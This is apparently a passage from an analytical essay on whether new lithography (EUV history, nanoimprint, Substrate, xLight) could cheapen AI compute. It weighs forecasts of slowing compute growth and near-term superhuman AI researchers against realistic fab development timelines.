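At 49% a year, it would take about 19 years. That is somewhat better, but still a dramatic slowdown.

Some readers replied that Nvidia's margins would shrink and make compute cheaper. Nesov answered that AI companies would spend the same money on more chips, so the extra growth would come before 2029 and make the later slowdown look even sharper. He estimated that lower margins would save at most 2.8 of the 22.5 years. He based this on a site with 100,000 H100s, which costs about $49,000 per chip, including nearly $34,000 for the server. If 90% of the server's price were margin, removing that margin would cut the total by about 60%.

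He meant the 90% as an extreme case. A later comment in the same exchange puts Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, and Bernstein's estimate for Blackwell was 29%. On Epoch AI's trend, cutting costs by that much would equal nine or ten months of progress.

Another commenter looked at the supply of chips instead of the money. He multiplied the growth in computing power per square millimetre (1.35 times a year) by the growth in AI chip production (1.65) and in the share of chips that go into one training run (1.5). The result is about 3.3, close to Nesov's 3.55. After the slowdown, he expected production to keep growing by about 30% a year and chips to improve by about 20%:

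1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56

Nesov doubted that world chip production is a good guide to what one company can afford. He also expected wafers to get more complicated, so silicon wouldn't get cheaper. But he accepted that the richest AI companies would probably keep spending more, by perhaps 10% a year on average. With that growth included, the two methods give nearly the same result, and the second 2,000-fold increase comes around 2045 instead of 2050.

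New lithography could contribute more in the supply-side version. Cheaper wafers would give a one-time gain, while machines that let chip makers expand faster every year would raise the growth rate. If production grew by 35% a year instead of 30%, the second 2,000-fold increase would come about 16 months sooner, though cleanrooms, memory and packaging would have to keep pace.

A third commenter asked why chips should keep improving at all. If chip sales stop growing, so will the research budgets that depend on them. Nesov conceded that he was using the old trend as an anchor, without much confidence that it would last. If it didn't, progress would slow further, and a one-time saving from cheaper wafers would equal more years of progress.

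### Promised dates and past delays

DNP plans to mass-produce its 10 nm imprint templates in 2027. Substrate wants its first customer designs ready for manufacture in 2028, and xLight hopes to produce its first wafers by then. But previous lithography projects have missed their target dates by many years.

EUV took about 33 years to get from its first images to a product. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the images in 1986 to an audience that seemed not to believe him (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). ASML started its own programme in 1997 and shipped two prototypes in 2006 (Hofman 2022, *Making EUV*). Samsung received a pre-production machine in 2010 but didn't sell a phone with an EUV-made chip until 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, had predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted that he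 was 13 years out.

Some of that delay had nontechnical causes. Engineers kept finding ways to print finer lines with DUV, which made EUV less urgent, and the crash of 2001 cut research budgets. Substrate and Canon can also use resists, precision stages and inspection tools that didn't exist when EUV began. It may be fairer to count from the first pre-production machine, which still leaves nine years. Substrate published its images in 2025, so the same interval would take it to 2034.

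EUV also had far more funding than Substrate's $100 million. Intel's chief executive approved $200 million for it in 1992, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML in return for shares. EUV's price rose as its schedule slipped. VerWey reports that suppliers were quoting $15 million to $20 million for a machine in 2001, and that it cost $120 million by 2010. If the price of Substrate's $40 million machine rose sixfold, it would cost about as much as an EUV machine does now.

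Imprinting is an even older idea than EUV. In 1979, Susumu Fujimori, also at NTT, patented a version that uses ultraviolet light, according to Asia Times. *Nanoimprint lithography continues to advance* (2004) reports that the chip industry's official roadmap had tentatively scheduled it for the 32 nm generation, due in about 2009. The roadmap also listed it for 22 nm, but chip makers stayed with optical lithography for that generation too, as Physics World notes.

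For more than 20 years, forecasts have usually put nanoimprint lithography two to five years away. In February 2015, Toshiba and SK Hynix set 2017 as their target for practical use (Toshiba, 2015). Clarke's *Toshiba adopts imprint litho for NAND production* relays a report that Toshiba would begin imprinting flash memory in its 2017 financial year. Later targets were 2019 and then 2025. DNP now expects mass production to begin by March 2029.

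The latest date could still be right, since EUV's critics were also right for years. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that no one would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. But by the time ASML's customers invested heavily in 2018, ASML had solved the problem of the light source's power, which had held EUV back longest. Canon has greatly reduced imprinting's flaws, but its customers still complained about them in 2025.

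### What takes so long

Even after a machine can print good lines, it takes years to reach volume production. In Patel and colleagues' best case for Substrate, the factory needs two more years to mature its process, customers take a year to design their chips, and production takes another year to reach volume. Counting from October 2025, that puts volume production in late 2029, which they call "ludicrous speed" by the industry's standards.

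The process comes first because every step affects the others. A new resist may print well but etch badly, or a hotter deposition step may distort the wafer and spoil the overlay. Engineers change something, make test wafers and measure the result. A complete wafer takes at least three months, so two years allow at most about eight full rounds. Engineers can test single layers much faster and run many experiments side by side, but some faults appear only in a finished chip.

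The factory then has to give its customers design rules, which state how narrow wires can be, how close together they can run and which shapes the process can print reliably. Designers also need models of how the transistors behave, and software that takes the rules and models into account. If the rules change late, designers may have to redo their work. Benschop told Hofman that after EUV's launch, chip makers needed one or two generations of manufacturing process to learn to use it fully.

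As production increases, engineers find flaws too rare to show up on a few hundred test wafers. They also have to keep the machines running. EUV was too slow to be affordable until ASML's early production light source reached 250 watts, which took years of setbacks.

An established company making a smaller change can move faster. In 2022 ASML planned to ship its first high-NA machines at the end of 2023 and expected customers to use them in volume production in 2025. Intel began shipping chips with high-NA layers in 2026. The schedule slipped by only about a year, but ASML already had a working EUV machine and a customer with a mature factory. xLight's plan is the most similar because it would leave most of the EUV machine unchanged.

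### AI may not wait

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects major AI advances much sooner than these machines could arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

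Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simple extrapolations, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

These forecasts have changed a lot in one year. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. Less than three months later, the group found that even its most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to the acceleration implied by METR's figures. The group published its November forecast quickly and says it may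 contain errors, but doubts that any would change the main conclusions.

If they are right, new lithography will play no part in the arrival of such systems. Companies would train them on chips from existing machines, in data centres already running or under construction. Even in Substrate's best case, volume production would start about two years after the expected date. A chip maker that wanted to switch sooner would still have to refit its lines, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant factory upgrade takes about two years.

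If the forecasts are several years too early, cheaper wafers are more likely to matter. New methods might then reach volume production in the early 2030s, when Nesov expects spending to have levelled off.

### Could AI speed up the machines?

If AI advances as forecast, it could help new lithography arrive sooner. An AI system that could do all white-collar work could simulate mirrors, write control software, propose resists and lay out customers' chips. It might also choose better experiments, so that a factory needed fewer rounds of test wafers. One reply to Nesov predicts that limited factory capacity will slow progress after 2028 unless AI can greatly speed up either AI research or the building of factories.

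*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* is sceptical, arguing that engineers have already tried most of the good ideas and that the industry has rejected X-rays twice. It expects AI tools to help with chip design but not to revolutionise it, because finding the best layout quickly becomes unmanageable as a chip grows. Its example of a modest gain is an AI system at Google that shortened the wires on one chip by 6.2%.

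The argument about layouts is weak, since human designers don't find the best layout either and AI only has to find a good one faster. Physical work is a more serious obstacle. AI can't make resist bake faster, and someone still has to polish the mirrors, build the cleanroom and run enough wafers to find rare flaws.

Patel and colleagues' four-year schedule gives a rough idea of the limit. Suppose that half of the process development and all of the customers' design work happens on computers, and that AI does it ten times as fast:

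1 + 1 + 2 / 10 = 2.2 years

This would nearly halve the schedule, but the remaining laboratory and factory work would still take two years, however fast the AI became. To shorten that part, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments or run the equipment better.

ASML and Nvidia would have the same help from AI. If AI-assisted design doubled performance per dollar every year, the rate seen when buyers moved to Blackwell, a 25% fall in the price of a chip would equal five months of progress instead of nine.
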